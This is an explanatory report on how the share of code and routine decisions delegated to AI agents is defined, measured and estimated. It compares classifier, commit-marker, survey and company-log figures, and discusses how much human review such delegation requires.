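# How much code and how many routine decisions are delegated to AI agents, and how much human oversight that requires

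## What does it mean to delegate code or a decision to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending a message or changing a record. Programmers now delegate a growing share of new software to agents, and companies are starting to delegate routine decisions, meaning recurring choices within set limits, such as approving a refund or assigning a support ticket to a team. Delegating work to an agent means letting it make some of the choices about how to do the work, and deciding how closely a person will check the result. Estimates of how much work agents do and how much checking it needs vary widely, partly because people use the same words to count different things.

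### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and compare the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is based on control over the steps, and covers systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, declined to choose among the definitions and set a working test. A system had to manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. (A tool call is one action taken through a tool, such as a database lookup or an outgoing email.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent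 autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the broadest definition, counting any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition also makes agents easiest to count, since the company that runs the model can see the tool calls.

The definitions all involve a loop. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. For example, an employee might ask an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as above the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then change its plan based on what it finds, without anyone having scripted those steps in advance. Staufer and colleagues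 point out that words like "choose" are shorthand for computation here and don't imply human-like intention.

Autocomplete suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types, then does nothing until the programmer accepts, so it lacks the loop that an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) places this sort of help at the bottom of a five-level scale, because the user does the planning and the software only assists on demand. Autocomplete still produces code, so "AI-written code" is a wider category than "code written by agents".

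Older automation also differs from agents in that it cannot choose its own next step. A traditional credit scorecard gives a loan applicant points for factors such as income and payment history, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. The lender sets the points and the cut-off in advance, so two applicants with the same data get the same answer. Such systems made large numbers of consequential decisions, often with no person involved, long before agents existed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by their cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, excludes traditional automation simply because no AI model runs it.

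Workflows and agents are harder to tell apart in commercial products. Of the 30 systems in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 13 are platforms on which a company typically lays out a workflow and lets an agent act inside some of its steps. A count of "decisions by agents" on such a platform could include the whole workflow or only those steps, and the two totals can differ widely.

### One change, from request to release

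Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order within an hour. A programmer or an agent starts by making a branch, a parallel copy of the shop's code that they can change without affecting the live version. They then add the work to the branch as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes. GitHub, the site where many teams keep their shared code, records who made each commit and when, usually with a short message. The first commit might add the cancel button, and a second might stop the warehouse from packing a cancelled order.

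When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks then build the software and run its tests, colleagues comment on particular lines, the author revises, and someone merges the request once the required reviews and checks are in order. Merging makes the changes part of the shared code. Customers see the cancel button only after the release, when the shop puts the new version into use, often together with many other merged changes.

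The reading and commenting in the middle is code review. Google defines it as review by someone other than the author, and has its engineers review essentially every change before it enters the company's code. Practice elsewhere varies widely. On GitHub, a team can protect its main branch so that nobody merges without an approving review, but the team has to switch this on, and developers can merge from the command line without opening a pull request. An agent can take over all of these steps, including the review, if a second AI program reads what the first one wrote. This still counts as code review, but a human is no longer checking the code.

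### Four degrees of delegation

The same agent can work on a very short leash or on none. Four degrees cover most of what companies do.

| Degree | In coding | In business |
|---|---|---|
| The AI suggests | Autocomplete proposes a line; the programmer accepts it or types on | An assistant drafts the answer to a complaint; an employee edits and sends it |
| The agent acts after approval | The agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command | The agent fills in an expense claim and submits it once the employee confirms |
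| The agent acts while a person can stop it | The agent edits and tests code while the programmer watches and can interrupt | The agent assigns support tickets while a supervisor follows the queue and can pause it |
| The agent acts alone | The agent updates a software component overnight and merges the change if the tests pass | The agent refunds every small order that meets the shop's conditions, and nobody is watching |

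Feng, McDonald and Zhang divide the scale differently, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is near the top because this user only signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. Even the observer has an emergency off-switch. More usefully, they argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run all day without supervision.

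Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how quickly such a choice can change. In February 2026 its default settings still required users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would start in a mode in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's tool calls. That model blocks actions it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Users who had set their own default could keep it. Anthropic's change moved everyone else on those plans from approving actions to watching them, or to not watching. According to the product's manual, *Permission modes*, later versions have the same default on every plan for interactive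 sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

It is safer to assign a degree of delegation to each action than to an agent as a whole. For example, Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic describes, runs agents overnight that try to improve its evaluation scores. The agents write the code alone and hand finished pull requests to engineers in the morning, who decide whether to merge them.

### A share needs a unit, a total and a rule

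A statement such as "AI writes half of our code" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Suppose a team merges 10 pull requests in a week, containing 20 commits and 1,000 new lines. An agent opened 4 of the pull requests and wrote 700 of the lines. Five of the commits carry an AI marker, which is a visible sign (such as a line in the commit message) that an AI tool wrote or helped with the change.

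| Unit | Total | Rule of attribution | AI's part | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | 10 merged | The agent opened it | 4 | 40% |
| Line of code | 1,000 new | The agent wrote it | 700 | 70% |
| Commit | 20 merged | It carries an AI marker | 5 | 25% |

All three figures are correct. They can differ this much if the agent's requests were long, or if programmers pasted some of its code into their own commits without a marker. If the team switched the markers off, the 25% would fall to zero even though the code would be the same. This matters most for outsiders, who often have little besides visible signs to estimate a share from.

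The choice of total can change the result as much as the choice of unit. If the agent had opened six more requests that the team rejected, it would have opened 10 of 16, or 62.5%, but its share of merged requests would still be 40%. If 400 of the new lines are tests, and the agent wrote 350 of those, leaving tests out lowers its share of lines from 70% to 58% (350 of 600). And if the shop's whole program is 100,000 lines long, the agent's 700 lines are 70% of the new code but only 0.7% of all the code.

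Attribution is the least settled of the three. A programmer may rewrite 100 of the agent's 700 lines before the merge, so those 100 lines have two authors. GitHub's "blame" feature shows who last modified each line, so it would credit them to the programmer. A log kept by the coding tool might credit them to the agent. Neither record measures how much thought the programmer put in, and some programmers who use agents think more about the instructions than about the code.

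### Why decisions are harder to count than lines

Decisions are harder to count than lines of code. Two people who agree on the counting rules will find the same 1,000 lines, but it is less clear where one decision ends and the next begins. When an agent handles a refund, the shop's manager sees one choice, to pay or to refuse. The agent's log may show twenty tool calls, such as looking up the order, reading the returns policy, issuing the payment and writing to the customer. Some of these only fetch information, and perhaps four change something. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day can therefore report 1,000 decisions, 4,000 consequential actions or 20,000 tool calls, because the word "decision" could refer to any of them.

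Anthropic had this problem when it studied how customers use its models. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. Nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic acknowledges that this method gives extra weight to work that needs many calls in sequence, such as repeated edits to a file. The figure therefore measures the volume of agent activity, and software engineering's share of customers or finished tasks could be much lower.

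Counting tool calls can also undercount decisions. An agent that reads a customer's angry message and does not pass it on to a manager has made a choice that matters to the customer, but that choice may not produce a tool call. Test designers have had to account for such omissions, and Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that marks an agent's answer correct if no tool call was necessary and the agent made none. Companies that count their agents' actions seldom have a list of the actions that should not have happened, so their totals leave out both right and wrong omissions.

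The sensible unit for oversight is probably the smallest piece of work that a person could usefully accept or reject. For refunds that is usually the refund and sometimes the payment, and for code it is usually the pull request. It would be convenient if forecasters counted in these units, but they generally don't have to.

### When a person checks, and how often

The strictest kind of check comes before the action, as with a permission prompt in a coding agent or a code review that requires approval before the merge. It can stop a mistake from having any effect, but the agent has to wait. One approval can also cover many actions. In the planning mode that Anthropic describes, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user edits and approves the whole plan before the agent starts.

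A check during the action means that someone watches the agent work and steps in if needed. This requires attention for as long as the agent runs, and it works only if the watcher can follow what is happening, which gets harder once the agent passes parts of a job to several others working in parallel.

A person can review what the agent did after it acts and undo it if necessary. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files freely and the programmer looks through the changes later. According to Google's *Critique*, human engineers can also force an urgent change into the code and have colleagues review it afterwards. Late checks suit actions that can be reversed. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its study as irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example, which would leave a lot of room for late checks. But the company's own model did the classifying,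 and it could not see what customers' systems did with the result. Finding mistakes also takes work. Code can be run and tested, but verifying what an agent has produced in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

A person can check just a sample of the agent's actions at any of these times. A manager who reads 50 of the day's 1,000 refunds, picked at random, learns roughly how often the agent errs, but this doesn't protect the other 950 customers from errors that day. Review coverage is the proportion of actions, decisions or pull requests that a person checks at all.

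These choices can greatly change the amount of human work without changing the AI's share. In the refund example, the agent's share is always 100% because it handles every case. The shop needs 20,000 checks a day if a person must approve each tool call, 1,000 if a person approves each refund, and 50 if a manager reads one in twenty. On the team of programmers, if merged pull requests grow from 10 a week to 50 and the agent still opens 40% of them, the agent's requests rise from 4 to 20 and reviewers have five times as much to read. If the agent instead opens all the requests but the team still merges 10 a week, there are still 10 to review. The review load, meaning the human hours that checking takes, depends on how many actions there are to check, so it cannot be calculated from the AI's share alone.

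## How can outsiders estimate the share of code written by AI?

Companies can log what their coding tools produce, but outsiders rarely see those logs, so they estimate the AI-written share from the style of public code, AI markers on it, or what developers tell them. Estimates for 2024 to 2026 range from under 1% to over 50%. Much of that range exists because researchers counted different things, but each method also has errors that push its result up or down.

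### Recognising AI-written code by its style

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for *Who is using AI to code?*, a study in *Science*. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. This one sorted functions in the programming language Python into human and AI code. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as calculating the postage for an order.

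To train the classifier, the researchers needed functions whose authorship was certain. They took human-written functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and added some from collections for 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change over time. They then produced an AI counterpart for each human function. One language model described in English what the function does and its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from that description alone.

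The matching matters because a classifier will learn any difference that helps it separate the two groups. If the human examples had come mostly from games and the AI examples mostly from websites, it could have scored well just by telling games from websites. The researchers used two models so that the AI version would resemble the original no more than its purpose required.

GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, then turned each function into a long list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and how data move between its variables. The classifier learned from these lists to distinguish AI functions from human ones. On functions outside its training set, it reached a ROC AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen AI function scores higher than a randomly chosen human function 96% of the time. It correctly identified 95% of AI functions on average (the true-positive rate).

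Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 31 million commits made to public Python projects on GitHub from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024. The sample included 100,097 developers in the US, and 2,000 developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of US developers' Python functions, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the research, also gives figures of 15% for Russia, 12% for China, and about 5% for the US in 2022. In the US, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers used it for 27%.

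The institute's headline is broader than its evidence, which covers only Python in public projects. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that other languages may differ, and that many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee. They are somewhat reassured that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar shares, although it is unclear whether those companies count the same thing.

The study also gives some evidence about how much code there is to check. The researchers compared each developer's output at different times and found that an increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits per quarter. The increase was 6.2% for experienced developers, and they found no significant effect for beginners. They think measurement error makes these estimates too low. Still, AI's share of the code rose much faster than the number of commits, at least up to 2024.

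### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The share of functions that a classifier flags is not yet an estimate of the AI-written share, because the classifier misses some AI functions and wrongly flags some human ones. The flagged share is the sum of the AI functions it catches and the human functions it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

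Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 20% of a sample, the true AI share is (20 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 17.6%. In a sample of 1,000 functions, AI would have written about 176 and humans about 824. The classifier would flag about 159 of the AI functions and 41 of the human ones, for a total of 200. If it flags only 6% of a sample, the same formula gives a true share of about 1.2%, and humans would have written most of the flagged functions.

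The correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, a flagged share of 20% would mean 16.7% AI code instead of 17.6%, but a flagged share of 6% would mean none. Errors in the rate therefore affect low estimates proportionally more, so the figure of 5% for the US in 2022 deserves more caution than the 29% for 2024. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the study's public data files, contains corrected shares with standard errors for each country and year.

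The estimate can be too low or too high. A classifier trained on code from older models may miss more of the code that newer ones write. If the true share is 29% and the classifier catches 80% of AI-written functions while its users assume it catches 90%, the corrected estimate is about 25.6%. Daniotti and colleagues tested their classifier on code from later models and from real conversations with chatbots. It still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining helped. People who read AI-written code every day may also start to write like it, which would raise the false-positive rate and inflate the estimate.

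Retraining the classifier will probably get harder. The researchers could trust that functions from 2018 were written by people because no model at the time was capable of writing them, but an ordinary function from 2026 might be AI-written. To be certain that new examples are human-written, someone would have to watch programmers work without AI, which is expensive on a large scale. The classifier also gives a single score to a function that a model drafted and a person half rewrote.

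The study's data end before coding agents came into wide use; Claude Code launched only in February 2025. The 29% figure therefore mostly measures autocomplete and code that people copied from chatbots, and is weak evidence of how much work developers now delegate to agents.

### Counting AI markers

Some AI coding tools may mark their commits, either by adding a line to the commit message that names the tool as co-author or by committing under their own account. To measure the share of marked commits, a researcher chooses a set of repositories (the stores that hold each project's code and its history), searches their commit records for the names of known AI tools, and divides the number of matches by the number of commits. The method takes little work, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't require guessing from the style of the code whether AI wrote it.

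The analyst firm RedMonk did this for fifteen widely used open-source projects. It picked five small, five medium and five large projects by number of contributors, and favoured code in C, an older programming language. According to its *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, the projects received about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, and only dozens of these, under 1%, were marked. Two projects accounted for 73% of the marked commits, and almost half of the projects had none.

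A much wider count, covering 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages (reusable pieces of software) that other programs depend on most, produced higher figures. The marked share of commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the rise came before April, and the monthly share then stayed between about 4.6% and 5.3%. Even in this wider count, marked commits were concentrated in a small share of repositories. Of the 3,533 repositories with any activity that year, only 687 had any marked commits, and ten accounted for 41% of all marked commits.

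The choice of projects explains most of the gap between these two counts. In the first half of 2026, a search for RedMonk's two types of marker gives 0.54% in RedMonk's fifteen projects, excluding merge commits, and 3.57% in the wider set. Adding two more types of marker raises each result by only about half a percentage point.

Signs of AI agents are far more common in public pull requests as a whole than in these established projects. The *Coding Agents Index* (2026), from the research group Amplifying, reported in August that 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests showed such signs. The latest edition, *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), gives 17.8% of 1,990 pull requests in samples up to 29 November, with 16.9% showing signs of Claude Code alone. The newer figure is better because its sample is more than three times as large.

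The drop from 21% to 17.8% could reflect chance or timing rather than a decline in agent use. With a sample of 600 pull requests, chance alone can move the result by about three points either way, and which pull requests are the most recent on GitHub depends on the hour and the day of the week. Amplifying's monthly figures for individual programming languages rose over roughly the same period. In Swift, which developers use for iPhone apps, the marked share of pull requests rose from 37.6% in July to 42.6% in October, and in Vue it rose from 10.1% to 16.3%.

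Amplifying put the marked share for October at 30.1% across 32 programming languages. This is much higher than the 17.8%, but it excludes pull requests in projects that don't fall under one of those languages. The 21% from August and the 30.1% from October are also not comparable, so they shouldn't be quoted as a trend.

Amplifying's volume figures call for even more caution. Its weekly count of pull requests with a Claude Code mark rose from 514,000 in August to 1.9 million in late November, while Claude Code's share of the samples stayed at 17% to 18%. Both can be right only if the total number of public pull requests also almost quadrupled in about three months. That's possible, but Amplifying warns that such large counts can swing by 30% to 40% between runs.

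### Why marker counts are lower bounds

An unmarked commit can still contain AI-written code. Autocomplete usually leaves no mark, and neither does code that a developer copies from a chatbot in the browser. OpenAI's agent Codex leaves no public mark when developers run it from the command line. Users can switch marking off in some tools. Many teams use a "squash merge", which combines all the commits of a pull request into one and can delete the marks. RedMonk argues that, for these reasons, its figure can only be too low.

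That is true of the number of commits in which AI took part, but not necessarily of the number of lines it wrote. If a developer writes 95 lines by hand and an agent writes 5, the commit may still name the agent as co-author. A count of commits treats it the same as a commit written entirely by the agent. Unmarked AI code probably far outweighs such cases, but nobody has measured this for the projects above.

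Instruction files for agents give some evidence of how much the counts miss. Developers who use agents often add such a file to the repository, for example with the project's rules on style and testing. In the wider count, 353 repositories had one in July 2026, and 125 of those had no marked commits in the preceding year. An instruction file doesn't prove that an agent wrote anything, but it would be odd if over a third of the projects that had prepared for agents didn't use them.

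Estimating the true share of AI-assisted commits from a marker count requires dividing the marked share by the marking rate, the proportion of AI-assisted commits that carry a mark. A marked share of 5.32% implies that AI helped with about 10.6% of commits if half of AI-assisted commits are marked, but about 53% if only one in ten is. No one outside the companies knows the marking rate, and it surely differs between tools and changes over time.

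A change in a tool's settings can also look like growth in AI use. According to Amplifying, the code editor Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then began to sign about a million a month. Cursor's users had not suddenly started using AI that month, but a plot of signed commits across all tools would show a jump that could easily be mistaken for a surge in AI-written code.

In the repositories behind the most-used packages, the rise in early 2026 came largely from Claude Code. Commits that named it as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, and the number of repositories with such commits grew from 39 to 190. Anthropic released two new models in February, so real growth in use is a plausible explanation. RedMonk suspects that new use and new labeling of commits both contributed to the increase, and sees no way to separate them with this kind of data.

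Marks can disappear just as suddenly. Amplifying counted 13,954 pull requests a week from GitHub's Copilot agent in August and 170 in late November. Its count for Google's agent Jules fell from 22,843 to 9. A change in how the agents sign their work, or in how Amplifying detects them, seems more likely than two large companies' products losing nearly all their public users within months, though Amplifying describes the Copilot agent's decline as real. Codex also seemed to disappear in November 2025, when Amplifying had to retire its signal for that agent and had not yet found a replacement.

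### Asking developers

Surveys can cover private code that outsiders cannot inspect. DX, which sells software for measuring the productivity of programming teams, asks developers each quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, then averages the answers. *AI-assisted engineering* (Reock, 2026) defines this code as AI-generated code merged "without major human rewrites or modifications".

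Reock's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) put the share of AI-written code at 27.4% across more than 500 organisations in early 2026, up from 22% in the previous report. In the next survey, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) put the average at 51.9% for April to June, and the final version of DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put it at 52.7%.

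The jump is less abrupt than the labels "first quarter" and "second quarter" suggest. The answers behind the 27.4% date from 17 October 2025 to 1 February 2026, so the midpoints of the two survey periods are about five months apart. DX's figures for earlier quarters have also changed. The July report gives 24% for the last quarter of 2025 and 34% for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 22% and 27.4% in the earlier reports. Different dates or a different set of companies could explain this. A forecaster's trend line would be steeper or flatter depending on which series they used.

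Developers' memory is a poor guide to how much of their code AI wrote. Few keep track of who wrote which line, and by the end of a quarter they have edited, moved and deleted much of the code. DX assumes that survey respondents think of how often they ask AI to do something, so it interprets their answers as the share of work they delegate to AI rather than the share of code it writes. Developers can misjudge even their own speed. In an early-2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well but believed it had made them faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

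The breakdown by frequency of use also raises doubts. DX groups developers by how often their companies' logs show them using AI tools. In the early-2026 survey, daily users said AI wrote 30.8% of their merged code, monthly users said 24.5%, and people with no recorded use said 22.3%. Someone who opens a tool once a month seems unlikely to get a quarter of their code from it. DX's explanation is that many developers use private accounts that don't appear in their employer's logs. That may be right, but one would also expect such similar figures if many respondents just picked a number that sounded reasonable.

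DX expects errors in both directions. Developers may undercount code from agents that work without them, and they may exaggerate AI's share if they think their employer wants to see AI use. Daniotti and colleagues note that people may also understate their AI use because they fear coworkers will judge them for it. The companies in the sample are also not typical, because they all chose to pay for a platform that measures developers' productivity.

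A survey that averages developers' answers will understate AI's share of lines if heavy users of AI also merge the most code, even when everyone answers correctly. Suppose one developer merges 9,000 lines, 90% of them written by AI, and a colleague merges 1,000 lines, 10% of them written by AI. Their answers average 50%, but AI wrote 8,200 of the 10,000 lines, or 82%.

### Recording edits as they happen

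DX now offers a measure that does not depend on developers' memory. DX's *AI Code Insights* describes a small program on the developer's computer that receives a signal each time a supported coding agent edits a file. When the developer makes a commit, the program works out which part came from the agent by comparing those edits with the committed code, not by guessing from style.

To weight commits by size, DX then multiplies each commit's AI percentage by its number of changed lines, adds up the results and divides by all changed lines, according to DX's *AI code percentage*. Commits without a measurement count as 0% AI, which can greatly lower the overall share. Suppose a team makes one commit of 100 lines at 80% AI, one of 300 lines at 20%, and one of 600 lines that the program failed to measure. The AI-written lines are 80 plus 60, or 140 out of 1,000, so the team's share is 14%. Without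 the unmeasured commit, it would be 140 out of 400, or 35%.

Most gaps in the data lower the result. The program does not capture agents that run in the cloud, which work with the least supervision. Code from unsupported tools or a browser can also count as human, as can AI-written lines that a developer rewrites. Developers can correct the percentage for their own commits, which could move it either way. DX warns customers not to treat the figure as a measure for their whole organisation until they have checked which machines, tools and repositories it covers.

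Outsiders can use this measure only if DX or its customers publish the results. In early 2026 DX promised to compare the recorded shares with the survey answers, which could show how far off developers' estimates are. If DX also counted AI markers in the same commits, it could estimate the marking rate, which outsiders don't know.

### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

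| Source | Code covered | Period | Unit | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Public Python projects, US developers | End of 2024 | Function | 29% |
| RedMonk | Fifteen widely used open-source projects | January to June 2026 | Commit | Under 1% |
| Wider marker count | 5,682 repositories behind the most-used packages | July 2026 | Commit | 5.32% |
| Amplifying | Recent public pull requests | Late November 2026 | Pull request | 17.8% |
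| DX | Merged code at organisations that use DX | April to June 2026 | Developer's own estimate | 52.7% |

The populations have little in common. Code that thousands of other programs rely on tends to have cautious maintainers, who may reject AI contributions or ask contributors to leave out the marker. Amplifying's samples of public pull requests include some from personal projects, where the author can merge anything. DX surveyed developers at companies, many of which encourage or require AI use. Shares of 1% in one group and 50% in another could both be accurate.

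The period each estimate covers matters because the tools have changed so quickly. About a year and a half separates the 29% of Daniotti and colleagues from DX's 52.7%. The 24-point difference is not a growth rate, because the first figure is a classifier's estimate for public Python functions and the second is what employees believe about their companies' code. It is safer to measure a trend by following one method on one population, and to check whether the tools' settings or the sample changed along the way.

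Results also differ because they count different units. A pull request counts as marked if an agent signed it anywhere that Amplifying looks, however much of it a person wrote. Commit counts depend on how often a tool saves its work, even for the same amount of code. Replit's agent, for example, commits after every prompt, so Amplifying credits it with 9 million commits but no pull requests.

Amplifying's 17.8% is the most relevant of these figures for review load because reviewers normally approve or reject whole pull requests. It is a lower bound for public code and cannot be extended to companies' private code, where most professional reviewers work. For private code, outsiders depend on surveys and what companies choose to publish.

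## What do companies report about their own code, and what do the percentages leave out?

Google and Anthropic have both reported steep rises in the share of their code that AI writes. In 2022, when over 10,000 Google developers had a tool that completed code as they typed, machine learning produced 2.6% of all added code, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google's figure was 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

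According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

Figures from other companies are patchier. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and it cites a similar figure from Salesforce. By January 2026, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their own code. One was Boris Cherny at Anthropic, where a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. Personal claims of 100% are weak evidence about a whole company, because the heaviest users of AI are probably the most likely to make them.

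### Measuring the share from a company's own logs

A company can log what its own tools write, much as DX's program records agents' edits. An editor with autocomplete can log each suggestion, its length and whether the programmer accepted it, along with everything the programmer types. The company can then count code as it enters the editor, or wait for the merge, compare the change with the logs and count only the code that survived.

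Suppose a programmer accepts 600 characters of AI suggestions, types 400, and deletes 300 of the accepted characters before the merge. AI's share is 60% if counted as the code is entered, but about 43% (300 of 700) if counted at the merge. Agents can widen this gap because they may rewrite a function several times after failed tests before the merge.

The definition in Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* counts code on entry:

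AI share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The formula doesn't count pasted characters. These might come from elsewhere in the same project or from a chatbot in the browser, so the formula can miss both human and AI work. If a developer accepts 400 characters, types 400 and pastes 200, the result is 50%. Google engineers have also used a version that adds pastes of under 1,000 characters to the total, which would lower the result to 40%. As worded, neither version subtracts characters that the developer later deletes.

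Autocomplete supplied half of the code at Google in mid-2024 by the character measure, and developers accepted 37% of its suggestions. A few months later, Pichai said AI supplied "more than a quarter" of all new code. AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved over one summer, so the two figures probably count different things. His total may include pasted or automatically generated code that the character measure omits.

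The definition was written for autocomplete, and Google probably had to change it as assistants became agents. An agent edits files directly, so the developer may never see a suggestion to accept. Counting only accepted suggestions would leave the agents' code out of Google's AI share, while treating everything an agent writes as accepted would bring the share close to 100% for any engineer who types only instructions.

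Google said that engineers approve the code counted in its 75% figure, but it did not say whether it was counting lines, accepted suggestions, commits, pull requests or merged code. The rise from 25% to 75% could therefore reflect both greater use of AI and a broader count, which makes the series hard to extrapolate.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figure

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told an interviewer that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly, a qualification that news reports often left out.

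Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the claim in October 2025. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He thought the share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as a script that someone runs once and never merges. His 50% is an informed guess based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Still, the choice of which code to count could change the result by tens of percentage points, and Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish a precisely defined figure.

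Anthropic has since come close to doing so. In a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, it defines its figure of more than 80% as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, also cover scripts and experimental code, the distinction Greenblatt drew.

Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Suppose the company merges 1,000 lines and attributes 800 to Claude, but Claude wrote another 50 that the system missed, and other software generated 100. People then wrote only 50 lines, so Claude wrote 850 of the 900 lines not generated by other software, or about 94%. Anthropic does not explain in the footnote how the system counts a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote.

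METR has since analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included counts of lines and pull requests, according to METR's list in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR was studying how much AI speeds up research, not who wrote the code. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public version is of limited use for checking the 80% figure.

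### Share of code and share of work

Programmers also decide what to build, find out why something failed and judge whether a result is good enough. A company can have AI write most of its code and still leave much of this work to people. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei says that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs as many engineers, perhaps more, because each can achieve more. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

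In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures AI's share of the work using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels, which run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at this level.

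Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Claude's share of the company's merged code was much larger, at more than 80% in May.

To build the index, Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its employees' work, including Slack messages and other internal documents. Models can read far more of these records than people could, but they may overstate AI's role, and they can't rate work that nobody wrote down. The boundary between "close direction" and "supervision" is also a matter of judgement. Over 60% of the work was at AL3, so a slightly more generous reading of that boundary could raise the 26% considerably. An outside rater could check the results by scoring a sample of the same records.

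Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that it screened more than a billion agent decisions that month (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). If both figures cover the same agents, each made about one decision every 80 seconds. These "decisions" are individual actions, closer to tool calls than to routine decisions.

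Hours are another possible measure of work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on an Anthropic study of its own staff, in which agents' total working hours overtook people's in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for every human hour.

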